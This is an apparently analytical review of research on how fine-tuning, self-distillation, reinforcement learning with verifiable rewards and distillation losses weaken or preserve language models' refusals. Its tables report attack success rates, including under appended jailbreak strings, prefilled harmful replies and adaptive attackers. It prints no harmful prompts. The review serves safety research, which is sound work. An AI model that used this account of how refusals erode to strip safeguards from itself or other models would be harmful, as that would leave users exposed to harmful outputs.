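In most SFT datasets, someone other than the model wrote the answers. Cross-entropy penalises the model for assigning a low probability to any token in those answers, so training on algebra solutions it didn't write changes its wording as well as its algebra. According to one account, this mismatch is what weakens refusals, because the model has to change more when the training text is further from what it would have written. On this account, any loss that trained the model towards the same text would do similar harm.

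If this account is right, changing who writes the text while keeping cross-entropy should change safety, and changing the loss while keeping the text should matter much less. Researchers have tested the first prediction more often than the second.

### Rewriting the answers and keeping cross-entropy

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) have Llama-2-7b-chat rewrite the answers it will be fine-tuned on. They show the model each question with the dataset's answer as a reference and ask it to respond in its own words. For mathematics, they keep the original solution if the rewritten one doesn't reach the right final answer. They then fine-tune the same model on the resulting dataset with ordinary cross-entropy, using LoRA and nearly the same settings as when training on the original answers.

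The team tested safety on AdvBench requests with and without an added string meant to stop the model from refusing. The original model responded safely to 99.81% of the requests without the string and 88.85% of those with it. The table shows the percentages after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Plain: original answers | Plain: rewritten answers | Altered: original answers | Altered: rewritten answers |
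|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.12 | 87.12 | 54.81 | 65.58 |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 98.27 | 99.23 | 87.31 | 94.42 |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.73 | 97.88 | 83.65 | 88.65 |
| Alpaca | 86.54 | 96.15 | 52.69 | 86.15 |
| Dolly | 81.73 | 96.35 | 26.54 | 72.69 |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 81.35 | 94.42 | 58.08 | 78.08 |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 91.54 | 95.96 | 61.54 | 87.50 |

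Rewriting made the model safer in all 14 comparisons. On GSM8K it also raised accuracy, from 31.9% to 34.4%, so the model did not keep its refusals by learning less mathematics. But on plain requests, rewriting recovered only 5 of the 17.7 safety points lost in ordinary tuning on GSM8K, compared with 14.6 of 18.1 on Dolly. This may be partly because some original solutions stayed in the GSM8K data.

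Yang and colleagues measured safety by searching replies for refusal phrases, which may exaggerate both the loss of safety and the recovery. This method can count a change of wording as harm, and training on the model's own wording would preserve those phrases. The model's style does seem to have changed a lot. After ordinary tuning on GSM8K, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model only 23% of the time, down from 66%. With solutions rewritten in the model's own words, the figure returned to 67%. The rewritten solutions therefore restored the model's general helpfulness completely but less than a third of the lost refusals, which suggests that mismatched text doesn't fully explain the loss on this task.

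### A model trained on its own answers

In a more extreme test, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned the same model on only those answers instead of the original ones. They otherwise followed the procedure they had used for the original data, with LoRA, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and five epochs, repeated with five random seeds. They counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench each version fulfilled.

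Training the model on its own answers left it much less harmful than training it on the original ones. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after the first epoch, then ended slightly below its starting level. The paper describes the original answers as human-written, but an OpenAI model generated the Alpaca answers, so what matters seems to be whether the text came from the model being trained.

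The result rules out the explanation that LoRA, reduced numerical precision or the optimiser damages refusals regardless of the data. It doesn't offer the tutoring company a remedy, because a model learns almost nothing from cross-entropy training on its own random samples. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the model a correct answer before it writes the training text.

The repeated runs are just as useful for judging other studies, because they show how much results can vary between runs with identical data and settings. Fine-tuning on the original data substantially raised harmfulness for both models tested, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on both datasets, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Part of this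 difference comes from random sampling of the replies.

The range of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.33 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points for a single run and 5.5 points for the difference between two runs. With this much noise, two losses tested with one run each would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically clear. Most cases are less noisy than this one, and rates near zero have less room to vary, but many of the gaps that studies attribute to a loss are smaller than 11 points and come from single runs.

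### Why the model's own text asks for less change

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) state the account mathematically in *THINKSAFE*. Their method repairs reasoning models (models that write out long chains of thought) that have lost some of their refusals. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful requests, each with an added instruction to refuse, and harmless requests without one. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest with cross-entropy and without the added instruction.

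Write $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy, $\alpha$ for the share of its normal answers to a prompt that the classifier accepts, and $p^+_{\text{ref}}$ for the distribution of those accepted answers. Let $r$ be any other source of accepted answers, such as a larger teacher. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+_{\text{ref}}).$$

The proof substitutes $p_{\text{ref}}=\alpha\,p^+_{\text{ref}}$, which holds on accepted answers, into the logarithm, and this produces the term $-\log\alpha$. If the model answers safely a quarter of the time, this term is about 1.39. Every source of safe answers is at least that far from the model, and only the model's own safe answers are exactly that far. A teacher's safe answers are farther away by the amount of the second term.

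For harmful requests, the instruction to refuse changes which safe answers the model prefers, so this method doesn't quite reach the minimum. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ the teacher's average extra distance on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ the extra distance that the instruction causes. The teacher's answers are then further from the original model by

$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h-\lambda H.$$

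Self-generated text does better whenever this is positive. Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on $H$ that is small if the instruction raises the probability of all safe answers by roughly the same factor, but they can't guarantee that it does. As an indirect check, they measured perplexity under the original Qwen3-1.7B and found 1.55 for the self-generated safety data and 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset from a larger teacher model.

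A model can stay close to its original version and still be unsafe. When the team left out the instruction and kept only prompts for which five ordinary answers were all safe, Qwen3-8B's combined rate of harmful replies and over-refusals rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. The full method reduced it to 4.5%. The filtered text was the model's own, but it mostly covered requests that the model already handled well. Training on familiar text can help a model keep its behaviour, but the model can only learn new behaviour from what the text contains. Text from another source can also work better than the model's own. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on STAR-1 gave a rate of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for self-generated data, although reasoning got somewhat worse.

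### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains on the model's own text. The model writes a solution, a program checks the result, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compares six RLVR models with two SFT models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. Both SFT models and five of the RLVR models were trained on mathematics, and the sixth RLVR model was trained on code.

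Each model answered 1,418 unsafe prompts from five sets, before and after training. One classifier gave every reply a harmfulness score from 0 to 4, and another labeled it harmful or not harmful.

| | Mean change in score (95% interval) | p-value | Mean change in harmful rate (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | 0.971 | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) | 1.000 |
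| SFT | 0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | below 0.001 | 24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests for an increase in harm, so values close to 1 mean the data showed no sign of an average increase. But the averages hide a pattern. The paper reports a harmful rate for each model on each of the five sets. Weighting those rates by the number of prompts gives one rate per model, and these combined rates reproduce the averages above.

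| Starting model | Training | Harmful rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (public model) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (team's own) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
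| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, mathematics (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, mathematics (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average fall in harmfulness comes entirely from a mathematics model that complied with most harmful requests before any of this training. The other four RLVR models all became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. For a company that starts from a chat model, it is more accurate to say that RLVR does little harm than to repeat the paper's claim that it maintains safety.

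The three 32-billion-parameter models share a starting point, but the RLVR model had a rise of 4 points, while the two SFT models had rises of 15 and 34. The loss is only one possible reason for this gap. The RLVR model learned from its own solutions, while the SFT models imitated fixed ones. The training problems came from different collections, and the SFT models are public releases whose developers chose their own settings. RLVR also had a KL penalty, and nobody reports how far each model moved from its starting parameters. The two SFT models differ by 19 points despite sharing a loss and a starting model, so other parts of the training clearly have a large effect.

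The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation. Its weight $\beta$ was 0.001 for the 32B model and 0.0001 for the 7B models. The paper shows that the best possible model under this objective multiplies the probability of each kind of solution by $\exp(g/\beta)$, where $g$ is its chance of being correct. With $\beta=0.001$, a kind of solution that is always correct gains a factor of $e^{1000}$ over one that is always wrong, so the penalty hardly restrains the model in the long run.

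The paper's explanation is a theorem. If correctness and safety are statistically independent among a model's possible answers, training for correctness leaves the average safety of those answers unchanged. The theorem treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on one prompt affects replies to others. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum.

A more direct comparison is possible between the gradients. Write $J$ for the model's chance of a correct answer on some problem, $R(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, and $p^+_\theta$ for the distribution of the model's own correct answers. Without the KL penalty,

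$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)=J\,\sum_y p^+_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y).$$

The last sum is the direction cross-entropy (summed over tokens) would move the model if it were trained on its own correct answers. For a single problem, the basic form of RLVR is therefore cross-entropy on the model's own correct answers, scaled by the success rate. A small example with three possible answers shows how much the choice of training text matters. As before, training raises answers with a negative gradient.

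| | Textbook's correct wording | Model's own correct wording | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.399 |
| Cross-entropy on the textbook | −0.999 | 0.6 | 0.399 |
| Cross-entropy on the model's own correct answers | about 0 | −0.398 | 0.399 |
| RLVR | about 0 | −0.239 | 0.240 |

Cross-entropy training on text from the textbook lowers the probability of the correct wording the model already prefers, and lowers it more than that of the wrong answer. RLVR doesn't do this, and neither does cross-entropy when the model writes the training text. RLVR may therefore disturb other behaviour less because the model writes the text it trains on, rather than because of its loss.

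The equivalence is limited because RLVR keeps collecting new text as the model changes, whereas Yang and colleagues collect it once, and because practical algorithms weight problems differently from the formula. A fair comparison would test RLVR against SFT on the model's own correct solutions, with the same problems and equal final accuracy. This paper doesn't include that comparison.

### Distilled students that later learn mathematics

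The author of the text may also affect how well refusals survive later training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining by rewriting harmful web pages and adding refusals. Such a model keeps its refusals well but scores poorly on general tests. The team tried to transfer SafeLM's safety to SmolLM2-1.7B, a more capable model of the same size with ordinary pretraining.

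In the on-policy version, the student continues prompts from the teacher's safety data, and training minimises reverse KL to the teacher on those continuations. The off-policy version minimises forward KL on text from the teacher. In both versions, cross-entropy on ordinary instructions and safety examples makes up 30% of the objective. Every student then trained on GSM8K for one epoch with the same cross-entropy loss and learning rate. The ASRs below are averages over four sets of harmful requests.

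| Source of the student's safety | Distillation text | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | None | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Teacher with ordinary safety training | Student's | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher | Teacher's | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher | Student's | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Before the mathematics training, the two students of the safety-pretrained teacher looked equally safe by ASR. Afterwards, one complied three times as often as the other, even though the mathematics data and loss were the same for both.

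On-policy text alone was not enough, since the student trained with the ordinary teacher ended at 15.82%. The benefit appeared only when the safety-pretrained teacher scored text that the student had written. Shang and colleagues argue that the teacher can then correct harmful continuations that it would never have written itself. They support this by showing that on-policy training greatly lowered the probability of harmful words at points where the original student used them. That test somewhat favours on-policy training, because the points it examines come from the student's own text.

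The study can't separate the effect of the text from that of the loss, because the two students differed in both who wrote their training text and the direction of KL. It also reports general accuracy only before the GSM8K training, so one student may have kept its refusals because it learned less mathematics. Average accuracy before that training was similar, at 48.2% for the on-policy student and 46.5% for the off-policy one.

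### OPSA and ThinkSafe on the same prompts

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* tests OPSA, an on-policy method related to Lee and colleagues' earlier ThinkSafe. As in ThinkSafe, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction. But in OPSA the student writes the training text, without that instruction, and training reduces an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL between student and teacher at every token. Both methods used prompts from the same collection and updated all the model's parameters. The combined safety score reflects both harmful replies and over-refusals, and higher is better.

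| Model | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.69 | 88.18 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.85 | 92.90 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.08 | 96.38 | 0.30 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.23 | 78.08 | 8.85 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 90.80 | 93.12 | 2.32 |

OPSA scored higher on all five models, by 4.00 points on average, and its reasoning scores were 3.04 points higher. But on Qwen3-1.7B, refusals of one set of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%. Under attacks that adapt to the model, OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of 20 comparisons. It did best when the attacker supplied the first words of a harmful reply, but it did worse than ThinkSafe on three models when another language model kept revising the request.

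The paper attributes the gains to the change of objective, but matched prompts leave several other differences:

- OPSA adds an instruction to be helpful on harmless prompts, while ThinkSafe samples those answers normally.
- ThinkSafe discards answers that Llama Guard rejects, while OPSA trains on everything the student writes.
- The OPSA team searched 30 instructions for one that made the frozen model refuse most often on HarmBench, which is also one of the safety tests.
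- All runs used a single random seed.

Changing only the instruction can make a larger difference than the reported gain. In smaller runs on Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA scored 64.2 with a weak instruction to refuse and 84.4 with the strongest. The student wrote the training text each time, and the form of the loss stayed the same.

In their own comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between ThinkSafe and an on-policy version. The combined rate of harmful replies and over-refusals, where lower is better, was 29.65% for ThinkSafe and 28.9% for on-policy training. The on-policy version used only reverse KL, with a simpler instruction and LoRA, and took 37 hours to train, compared with about 3 hours for ThinkSafe including data generation. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with a reward for safety, did worse, at 37.0%. The papers' results show that on-policy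 training can work, but they conflict on whether it beats cross-entropy on text the model wrote in advance.

### Changing the loss while keeping the text

In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues ran a rare test of the second prediction. They replaced cross-entropy with forward KL over the whole vocabulary for harmless prompts, still using text from the frozen copy, and kept cross-entropy for harmful prompts. The combined rate fell from 29.65% to 26.4%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 43.97% to 45.5%.

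Cross-entropy on text sampled from a teacher has the same average gradient as forward KL, so the improvement probably came from less noise or from chance. A three-point change on one small model is well within the variation that Fraser and colleagues saw between seeds. Llama Guard's filtering may also have contributed, because it removes some answers from the sampled text but not from the frozen copy's probabilities.

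Shang and colleagues found a larger effect of the loss when they taught Llama-3.2-3B with the same safety-pretrained teacher. The student wrote the text under both losses they compared. The student and teacher divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond directly. One loss groups the tokens that cover the same stretch of text, then compares the distributions. This loss gave the student an ASR of 11.57% after GSM8K training. A simpler loss, which pairs tokens by position and compares only their ranked probabilities, gave an ASR of 23.58%, worse than the 18.74% of a student with ordinary safety training.

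So the loss can matter even when the training text has the same author. But the simpler loss often compares unrelated words, so it is more a faulty training signal than a reasonable alternative. There is less evidence that the choice between sound losses matters. On OPSA's student-written text, changing the direction of the KL divergence moved the combined safety score by less than one point on the one model tested.

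In the main comparison by Shang and colleagues, the on-policy student ended 10.3 points below the off-policy one. Write $\text{ASR}(\ell,\rho)$ for the rate after distillation with loss $\ell$ on text from $\rho$. The difference has two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{ASR}(\text{reverse},\text{student})-\text{ASR}(\text{forward},\text{teacher})\\
&\quad=\big[\text{ASR}(\text{reverse},\text{student})-\text{ASR}(\text{forward},\text{student})\big]\\
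&\qquad+\big[\text{ASR}(\text{forward},\text{student})-\text{ASR}(\text{forward},\text{teacher})\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of the loss, and the second is the effect of the text. Calculating either one requires a student trained with forward KL on its own text, which the study doesn't include. Also training a student with reverse KL on the teacher's text would show whether the effect of the loss depends on which model wrote the text.

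Cross-entropy can't fill every cell of such a design, because using it on the model's own text requires a filter, a reference answer or an added instruction, and each of these changes the text's content as well as its author. The KL losses don't have this problem, and the two missing runs would take about the same resources as the two the team has already done.

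## Distillation on harmless data, and why task-specific cases are little studied

Shang and colleagues used distillation to make student models safer, but most developers use it to make a small model good at a task. Developers who train on soft targets can choose from many losses. Researchers have compared these losses for years, almost always by utility.

### Losses ranked by the quality of the output

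Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained students on a teacher's soft targets in 2015, which amounts to minimising forward KL. Kim and Rush (2016) extended the idea to whole sentences, using beam search to find the training text. In 2020 Tu and colleagues introduced a translation loss that approximates reverse KL. Wen and colleagues then put such losses into one family, the f-divergences:

$$D_f(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_{v\in V}p_S(v)\,f\!\left(\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}\right),$$

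where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives forward KL, and $f(t)=-\log t$ gives reverse KL. With $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, the sum becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For the student and teacher in the three-token example, it is 0.1.

Wen and colleagues ran one of their tests on DART, a dataset of structured records paired with written descriptions. They scored the students with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with reference texts. A student that learned only from the reference texts scored 43.12. Distilled students scored 45.63 with reverse KL, 46.24 with forward KL, 46.85 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and 46.95 with total variation distance. The team concluded from gaps of about this size that symmetric losses work better than either direction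 of KL.

Researchers kept the same priorities when the student models became large language models. Budathoki and colleagues credit MiniLLM (2024) with introducing reverse KL for generative language models, and they place it and DistiLLM (2024) in a line of work that prioritizes task utility. Piskorz and colleagues tested general ability as well as task accuracy, but not refusals. Some comparisons do track refusals. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) is one of these, but it trains on data that includes harmful requests.

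Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes the assumption behind this practice. A typical paper shows that a student model scores about as well as its teacher on the main measure, and readers conclude that the two are also similar in other ways, such as how reliably they refuse. The conclusion doesn't follow, because training compares only certain outputs on certain prompts.

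Wang supports the point with a checklist of 50 works. Four of them concern refusal, and only one tests how distillation affects it. Wang calls the list representative but not systematic, so it illustrates the gap but can't be used to estimate its size.

Wang proposes measuring such losses as the difference between teacher and student on suitable test prompts. This could mislead for refusals, because a student that starts out safer than its teacher could lose refusals and end up closer to the teacher. So the tutoring company would need to know how often the student complied before distillation.

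Distillation can have other side effects that task scores miss. Wang cites studies of memorisation in which the risk of leaking training data depended on the distillation loss. Researchers studying distilled code models found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy didn't reveal. Neither result concerns refusals, but the first shows that the choice of loss can affect a property that nobody was optimising.

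### Why safety went unmeasured

Researchers have stated reasons for only part of this gap, and the rest is inference.

One likely reason is that early student models had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so an ASR would have meant little. Wen and colleagues, for example, made their students from BART, T5 and DialoGPT, older models for tasks such as summarisation, translation and conversation, and usually cut them down to four layers. Their paper doesn't give this as a reason for leaving out safety. This reason also doesn't explain the gap in recent work, where the student is often a chat model.

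Safety researchers concentrated on SFT, the method Qi and colleagues used in their experiments. Those influential experiments probably led the field to focus on cross-entropy, but this is also an inference.

One obstacle is that researchers can't always access the teacher's probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They call distillation from its probabilities infeasible because OpenAI doesn't expose the model's logits, so they trained on its written answers instead. Open models remove this obstacle, but a teacher and student from different families may still divide text into different tokens, as in Shang and colleagues' Llama experiment.

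Researchers may also have considered task data low-risk. Eiras and colleagues' results for ordinary prompt formats could encourage that view, although *DataRx* has since challenged it. Both studies used SFT. Wang accepts that the main score may be enough for a narrow task with stable inputs and limited consequences. A mathematics tutor has a narrow task, but its inputs aren't stable because pupils can type anything.

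Budathoki and colleagues say they used general instructions, rather than code or mathematics, so that differences between subjects would not obscure the effect of the prompt format. They note that code has its own formatting cues, which could interact with a chat template, while mathematics is mostly plain text.

In the closest task-specific study, *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) found that a student model became less safe after distillation on harmless medical answers, but they used only cross-entropy. No published study appears to have distilled a chat model on mathematics or code with two or more losses and then tested whether it still refused harmful requests.

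### Four losses on the same harmless instructions

Budathoki and colleagues come closest to a test of the loss, although they designed their experiments to study prompt templates. They used three teacher–student pairs, each from one model family:

- Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B
- Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B
- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B

All six are chat models. The students trained with LoRA on 11,435 Dolly examples for eight epochs, or about 1,430 updates with batches of 64. The main distillation loss weights cross-entropy and forward KL equally, and the paper includes SFT for comparison. In an appendix, the team also tests reverse KL and a combination of forward and reverse KL.

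The team tested every loss on SORRY-Bench and on a set of 1,600 requests built from HarmBench, each with its own automated judge. It measured utility by averaging ROUGE-L over four sets of general instructions. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. The table gives the results for training with the chat template.

| Student | Loss | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | Utility |
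|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before training | 12.18% | 26.72% | 19.84 |
| | SFT | 22.50% | 28.71% | 29.10 |
| | Forward KL and cross-entropy | 39.75% | 30.86% | 29.03 |
| | Reverse KL | 26.63% | 30.31% | 29.98 |
| | Forward and reverse KL | 26.38% | 30.42% | 29.29 |
| Gemma | Before training | 11.56% | 16.04% | 22.35 |
| | SFT | 13.25% | 53.18% | 30.05 |
| | Forward KL and cross-entropy | 19.56% | 51.36% | 30.18 |
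| | Reverse KL | 16.88% | 41.29% | 30.63 |
| | Forward and reverse KL | 13.94% | 38.11% | 30.25 |
| Qwen | Before training | 17.69% | 36.29% | 22.46 |
| | SFT | 31.94% | 41.67% | 29.15 |
| | Forward KL and cross-entropy | 30.81% | 40.99% | 28.95 |
| | Reverse KL | 29.38% | 40.00% | 29.03 |

Within each model family, the trained students' utility scores are less than one point apart, so a developer who looked only at utility would have little reason to prefer any of these losses. Yet Gemma complied with 53% of the SORRY-Bench requests after SFT and 38% after training with both directions of KL. The choice of loss hardly changed Qwen's compliance.

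Whether SFT was safer than distillation depended on the model and the test. SFT gave the lowest ASR on both tests for Llama and the highest on both for Qwen. For Gemma, it gave the lowest on one test and the highest on the other.

Results varied more consistently with the direction of KL. Reverse KL had a lower ASR than forward KL with cross-entropy in all six comparisons in the table, and slightly higher utility each time. The higher utility is evidence against the explanation that the reverse KL students kept more refusals because they learned less. But most of the difference in ASR comes from two comparisons, Llama on HarmBench (13 points) and Gemma on SORRY-Bench (10 points). The other four gaps are below three points. Without the chat template, reverse KL had the lower ASR in four of six comparisons.

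The rates seem to come from one training run per condition. Given the variation Fraser and colleagues found between runs, a clear result could require a gap of about 11 points. Gemma's 15-point gap between SFT and the combined KL loss is larger than that, but its 10-point gap between forward and reverse KL falls just short.

### What changed along with the loss

The main distillation loss is half SFT. If both of its terms use the same text, its gradient at one position is

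$$\tfrac12\big(p_S(v)-\mathbf 1[v=y]\big)+\tfrac12\big(p_S(v)-p_T(v)\big)=p_S(v)-\tfrac12\big(\mathbf 1[v=y]+p_T(v)\big).$$

The student therefore learns a target halfway between Dolly's answer and the teacher's probabilities. In the three-token example, the targets for "Sure", "Sorry" and "The" are 0.85, 0.025 and 0.125. Replacing only half of the SFT loss could have a smaller effect than replacing all of it.

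The two terms may not have used the same text. The printed formula for forward KL averages over answers generated by the teacher, although the team could also have compared the models' probabilities on Dolly's answers. If the teacher generated new answers, the distilled students were trained on text that the SFT students weren't. The paper gives no formulas for the other two KL losses, so it's unclear whether they include cross-entropy.

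The teacher's own tendency to refuse may also have affected how the losses ranked. The paper's detailed utility results describe the teachers as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning on Dolly with the chat template raised the larger Gemma model's SORRY-Bench ASR from 12.05% to 46.36%. If that version served as the teacher, the distilled students were trained to match a model that had already lost many of its refusals.

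The paper also lists only one learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. The team didn't tune the rate for each loss or report how far each student moved from its original parameters, so a difference in step size could still explain part of Gemma's result.

### Doubts about some of the numbers

Llama's most alarming result is its HarmBench rate of 39.75% with forward KL, but other results in the paper cast doubt on it. On SORRY-Bench, the same student is only about two points above the SFT student. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the paper appears to print some SFT results as fractions in a table of percentages. For example, the Llama SFT student's AdvBench rate appears as 0.04, presented as an improvement on the original 2.98%. If 0.04 means 4%, safety got worse, and the rate is close to the 4.99% for forward KL. If the fractions are read as percentages in this way, SFT and forward KL with the chat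 template differ by less than two points on both tests in all three families.

The forward KL student trained without the chat template has a similarly odd HarmBench ASR of 29.81%, while the other three losses gave 12.19% to 12.56%, almost the same as before training. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the HarmBench test after removing the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn. This raised the ASR of every other model they tried, including the original Llama, but lowered the two forward KL Llama students to 25.75% and 17.50%. These students may be unusually sensitive to the markers, or the original measurements may contain an error. Excluding the 39.75%, Llama's losses are within about four points of each other on HarmBench.

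Some other entries are inconsistent. For Gemma after SFT without the chat template, the SORRY-Bench ASR is 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another. The higher figure matches Llama's rate after SFT with the template, which suggests a copying error. Llama's utility before training is listed as both 19.84 and 18.77, but the lower number is its score on Dolly alone.

Utility is also measured more narrowly here than it would be for a mathematics tutor, because ROUGE-L scores answers by how closely their wording matches the reference, not by whether they are correct. On Vicuna, one of the four instruction sets, SFT and forward KL with the chat template slightly lowered the score in every family. Much of the average gain may therefore come from learning the style of Dolly's answers.

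### Effects of the chat template

The prompt format often mattered more than the loss. Across all the losses, the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench results allow 22 comparisons between training with and without the chat template, and ASR was higher with the template in 21 of them. The exception is the HarmBench result for Gemma after SFT, one of the results that may contain an error. With reverse KL, Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 41.29% with the template and 18.86% without it, a difference of 22 points, which is more than twice the gap between forward and reverse KL.

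Unlike the comparison of losses, this comparison doesn't hold utility equal. Students trained without the template scored roughly four to seven points lower on utility, perhaps because all the tests used the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker learning can't explain the better safety, because Llama distilled without the template had lower utility than Llama after SFT with it, but a higher HarmBench ASR. This argument relies on the doubtful 29.81% figure. With reverse KL and no template, utility was almost the same, but the ASR was only 12.56%.

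Training without the template doesn't fully protect refusals. Some of the damage still occurs, but it shows mainly when the model is tested in the format used for training. When the team also left out the template during testing, students trained without it complied far more often than the original models. On SORRY-Bench, the ASR rose from 19.92% to 40.99% for Gemma, from 35.15% to 50.61% for Llama and from 44.92% to 57.65% for Qwen.

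The team suggests training without the chat template and deploying with it. This could help a company that runs the model as a service, because the company's software adds the template to every message. It would offer less protection if the company published the model, since users could then leave the template out.

Mixing the formats may be a better compromise than the paper's phrase "limited mitigation" suggests. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, utility reached 29.60, about 91% of the way from the no-template score to the full-template score, while the SORRY-Bench ASR rose to 38.94%, only 61% of the way. For Llama, mixing produced 90% of the utility gain and 23% of the rise in ASR. Gemma's scores with forward KL and the template on half the examples were also close to its scores with both directions of KL and the template on all of them (utility 30.25, ASR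 38.11%). Changing the format of half the data therefore reduced the harm about as much as changing the loss did.

The teacher and student process the prompt separately, so the team could also format it differently for each. This table shows the SORRY-Bench ASR for forward KL.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | No template | 27.36% | 19.18% |
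| No template | Chat template | 26.36% | 16.90% |
| Chat template | No template | 28.33% | 18.33% |
| Chat template | Chat template | 30.86% | 51.36% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. But for Gemma, the large rise occurred only when both models used the chat template. The two mixed conditions, in which only one model used it, differ by no more than two points on either SORRY-Bench or HarmBench. The paper also gives no utility scores for the mixed conditions, so those students may have stayed safe because they learned little.

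### Changes in the refusal direction

The team also looked for changes inside the students. Earlier research had found that a chat model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts along a particular direction, and that this direction influences whether the model refuses. To estimate it, Budathoki and colleagues recorded the activity as a list of numbers, or vector, for each prompt. They averaged these vectors over harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and harmless prompts from Dolly. With $\bar h_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$ for the two averages, the refusal direction is

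$$r=\frac{\bar h_{\text{harm}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{harm}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}}\|}.$$

They compared each student's direction with that of the original model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also measured how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie along the student's own direction. Substituting the formula for $r$ gives

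$$(\bar h_{\text{harm}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}})\cdot r=\|\bar h_{\text{harm}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}}\|,$$

so this gap is simply the distance between the two averages. All these students trained with forward KL and cross-entropy.

| Student | Training format | Similarity to original direction | Gap before training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Chat template | 0.53 | 368.78 | 175.60 |
| | No template | 0.99 | 368.78 | 355.76 |
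| Llama | Chat template | 0.75 | 20.38 | 18.48 |
| | No template | 0.97 | 20.38 | 20.87 |
| Qwen | Chat template | 0.54 | 118.45 | 83.21 |
| | No template | 0.99 | 118.45 | 110.69 |

Training with the chat template changed the direction much more in every family. That fits the higher ASRs, but the size of the change doesn't predict the size of the harm. Gemma and Qwen have almost the same similarity, yet their SORRY-Bench rates rose by 35 and 5 points, respectively.

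The result is also harder to interpret because the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the dataset used for training. A student may process Dolly prompts differently because it has learned to answer them, and this alone would change the estimated direction. The team also used the chat template when recording the activity, so students trained without it would look more like the original model.

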